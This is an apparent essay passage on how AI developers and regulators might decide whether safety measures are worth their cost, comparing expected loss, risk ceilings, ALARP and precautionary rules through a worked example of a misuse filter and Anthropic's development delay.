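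The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with its model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Most of the progress continues during the six weeks because Anthropic's research does.

Suppose the delay cost Anthropic $2 billion, and dangerous capabilities would bring a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, so postponing that harm by two and a half days is worth about $68 million. If postponement were the only benefit, the delay would cost about 29 times what it was worth.

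But Anthropic said the delay was mainly for security and alignment work. If the extra six weeks of that work lowered the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.2 percentage points, the delay would break even without postponing anything. The forecast does not include an estimate of that reduction, and no red-teaming result could provide one. Anthropic can use a break-even calculation to work out how much the work has to reduce the risk, and the same calculation shows critics that the figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't settle whether the delay is worthwhile.

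The forecast is more useful for comparing ways of slowing down. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. Lifland reports that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. If the aim is to slow down, repeated waits seem better than the single delay unless they cost more than about five times as much.

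Judging each measure separately can miss its effect on the chances of adopting others. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A small delay might fail the calculation by itself but still be worthwhile if it made such an agreement more likely. The developer would have to include that effect in Δ, and its estimate would be little better than a guess.

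### One filter under four rules

The remaining objections come from people who would use a different decision rule. We can compare the rules using the middle case from the filter decision, in which an attack kills 5,000 people and costs 50 billion dollars. The model raises the yearly probability of an attack by 2 in 1,000, and the filter halves that increase. This prevents 50 million dollars of expected harm a year, or five expected deaths. The average uplift ratio of 1.4 now comes from a 20% chance that the model triples attackers' chances of success and an 80% chance that it gives no help.

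The table shows what each rule recommends if this filter costs 15, 100 or 275 million dollars a year.

| Rule | 15 million | 100 million | 275 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Adopt | Skip | Skip |
| Ceiling of 1.5 in 1,000 on added risk | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| As low as reasonably practicable, with a factor of 3 | Adopt | Adopt | Skip |
| Weak precaution, with a moderately informative study available | Adopt | Wait | Skip |

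All four rules favour the cheap filter. They differ on how far a filter's cost may exceed its expected benefit and on what to do while the evidence is poor.

### A fixed ceiling on risk

A risk ceiling doesn't take cost into account. If the filter costs 275 million dollars, a ceiling that requires it makes the developer pay 55 million for each expected death prevented, more than five times the usual value of a statistical life. A looser ceiling of 3 in 1,000 would let the developer refuse the filter even if it were free. Under a stricter ceiling of 0.5 in 1,000, the filter wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to hold back the model. A ceiling leads to the same decision as expected loss only if whoever sets it has already weighed the costs.

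Fairness is the main reason to accept that inefficiency. People who might die in an attack never agreed to the risk, and the time a chatbot saves someone else doesn't compensate them. A ceiling also doesn't require pricing the harm, which helps with extreme-tailed harms whose average cost depends on an arbitrary limit. A regulator can combine the rules by setting a ceiling and requiring any further mitigation that is worth its cost.

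A ceiling can limit each person's risk or the probability of many deaths at once, and this choice matters as much as the ceiling's level. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. In the filter example, the unfiltered model causes ten expected deaths a year. Among 340 million Americans, that is an average annual risk of 1 in 34 million per person, thousands of times below Starr's limit. A limit on each person's risk therefore hardly constrains a rare disaster, so a regulator worried about disasters also needs a limit on the probability of many deaths at once.

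Developers' own safety frameworks mostly lack a usable ceiling of either kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors' models, so a ceiling set this way could rise whenever a competitor became less careful. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

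Many frameworks use thresholds for what a model can do, which differ from ceilings on risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold that models might cross while risk is low is fine for triggering closer attention, but it would be a poor basis for stopping development.

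A ceiling also needs someone to enforce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that can move its own ceiling is in effect deciding case by case, although flexibility is sensible when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing.

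### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. In its usual legal form, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With a disproportion factor g, the rule is to adopt when

C < g × H × Δ

This is the cost-ratio rule with the harm multiplied by g. If g is 3, the filter is worth adopting at a cost of up to 150 million dollars a year, or 30 million for each expected death prevented. ALARP and expected loss therefore give different answers only for measures that cost between one and g times their expected benefit.

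One justification for g is that the company bears the cost while strangers bear the harm. Another is that the estimate of C usually comes from the company, which has a reason to exaggerate it. If developers typically reported twice the true cost, a g of 2 would correct for that. But a regulator that has already raised H because people dread epidemics, or because the victims didn't consent, should not count those reasons again in g. A large g can also waste money that would have saved more lives elsewhere.

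Some engineers use ALARP without a factor. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI model should help check X-ray images of welds. In one arrangement, an inspector examines every image for 350 pounds. In another, the inspector sees only the images the model flags as seriously damaged. From a test on 246 images, they calculate a posterior for each kind of mistake and combine it with the costs of repairs and failures.

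Their published inputs imply that using the model saves about 306 pounds on every sound weld. On every cracked weld it costs about 2,090 pounds more, mainly because the model misses some cracks. If cracks are the only defect, using the model is cheaper when the share of sound welds is above

2,090/(2,090 + 306) ≈ 87.2%

This is ordinary expected loss. The example puts the model at an unfair disadvantage by assuming that inspectors never make mistakes, but it shows that ALARP can use the same posteriors as the cost-ratio rule, with g as the only extra input a regulator has to supply.

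### Precaution and sandboxes

Precautionary rules range from mild to extreme. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, calls this the weak form. The strong form requires the people proposing an activity to prove that it is safe, with no mention of costs. The most extreme form forbids an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not happen, a standard that no AI model could meet.

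The weak form is compatible with expected loss. Kaivanto takes the ratio of the expected cost of wrongly restricting a technology to the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should restrict the technology at once if the ratio is very low, allow it at once if the ratio is very high, and otherwise wait and monitor.

For the filter, wrongly restricting means requiring it when the model gives no help, which wastes C. Wrongly allowing means leaving it out when the model triples attackers' chances. In that case the filter would have prevented 250 million dollars of expected harm a year, so the mistake costs 250 million minus C. With C in millions, the ratio is

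(0.8 × C)/(0.2 × (250 − C))

This ratio is about 0.26 when the filter costs 15 million dollars and 2.7 when it costs 100 million. Someone who considered only expected loss would adopt the filter when the ratio is below 1 and skip it when the ratio is above 1.

Suppose the regulator could commission a study whose result, either way, would be three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The study could change the decision only if the ratio were between 1/3 and 3. The regulator should therefore require the 15-million filter now and consider waiting for the study before deciding on the 100-million one. At 275 million, the filter costs more than the harm it would prevent even if the model triples attackers' chances, so no study could justify it. If the study couldn't distinguish the hypotheses, no ratio would justify waiting for it. Kaivanto's more general model gives the same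 result.

A study isn't worth buying just because it could change the decision. For the 100-million filter, this study has a 35% chance of favouring adoption, and adopting would then gain about 7 million dollars a year. The study is therefore worth about 2.5 million dollars for each year that the decision lasts. The largest laboratory trial of uplift cost 1.9 million dollars, so waiting would be only just worthwhile if the decision lasted a year. A precautionary rule that recommended waiting across the whole middle range, without comparing the study's value with its cost, would sometimes cause a delay that wasn't worthwhile.

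A *regulatory sandbox* makes waiting safer by letting a company test a product on a limited scale and for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Fewer people are exposed, so wrongly allowing the product does less harm while the regulator learns. But Kaivanto argues that sandboxes suit general-purpose models badly, because nobody can credibly say how bad each possible mistake would be when a model has so many uses. A filter for one field, tested with vetted biologists, seems a better candidate. The test could show how much legitimate work the filter blocks, but very little about how well it stops attackers, because they wouldn't apply to take part.

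### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. They say these groups use a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify adopting AI quickly under weaker safety standards than those for nuclear power. They object less to any particular formula than to who applies it. Their main concern is military AI, but the criticism also applies to a developer that calculates its own break-even ratio.

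Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Starr also distinguished ways of valuing harm, including one under which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. In an autocratic society, Starr thought, the cost of accidents would be proportional to the expected direct harm, and decisions would be rather automatic. Multiplying expected deaths by 10 million dollars is uncomfortably close to this autocratic approach.

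Expected loss doesn't require that valuation. A public body could give extra weight to long-lasting harms, to deaths among people who get no benefit from AI, or to disasters that kill many people at once, without changing the arithmetic. Khlaaf and West themselves want society to agree on a trade-off between risk and benefit, so their argument is stronger against letting companies compare costs and benefits privately than against the comparison itself. The sensible division is for developers to supply evidence about Δ and C, with outside checks, and for legislators or regulators to set H, any ceiling and any disproportion factor.

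Their suspicion of arms-race reasoning is well founded, because such reasoning can be used to reject almost any mitigation. A developer can claim that a filter would slow it down and let a less careful rival take the lead, then add the resulting catastrophe to C. If the catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars, raising its probability by just 0.01 percentage points adds 100 million dollars to C, enough to rule out even the 15-million filter. The claim may sometimes be true. But a developer that relies on it should state the probability, explain where it came from and publish the result without it, so that others can see whether the filter was rejected because of its other costs or because of a claim about a competitor.
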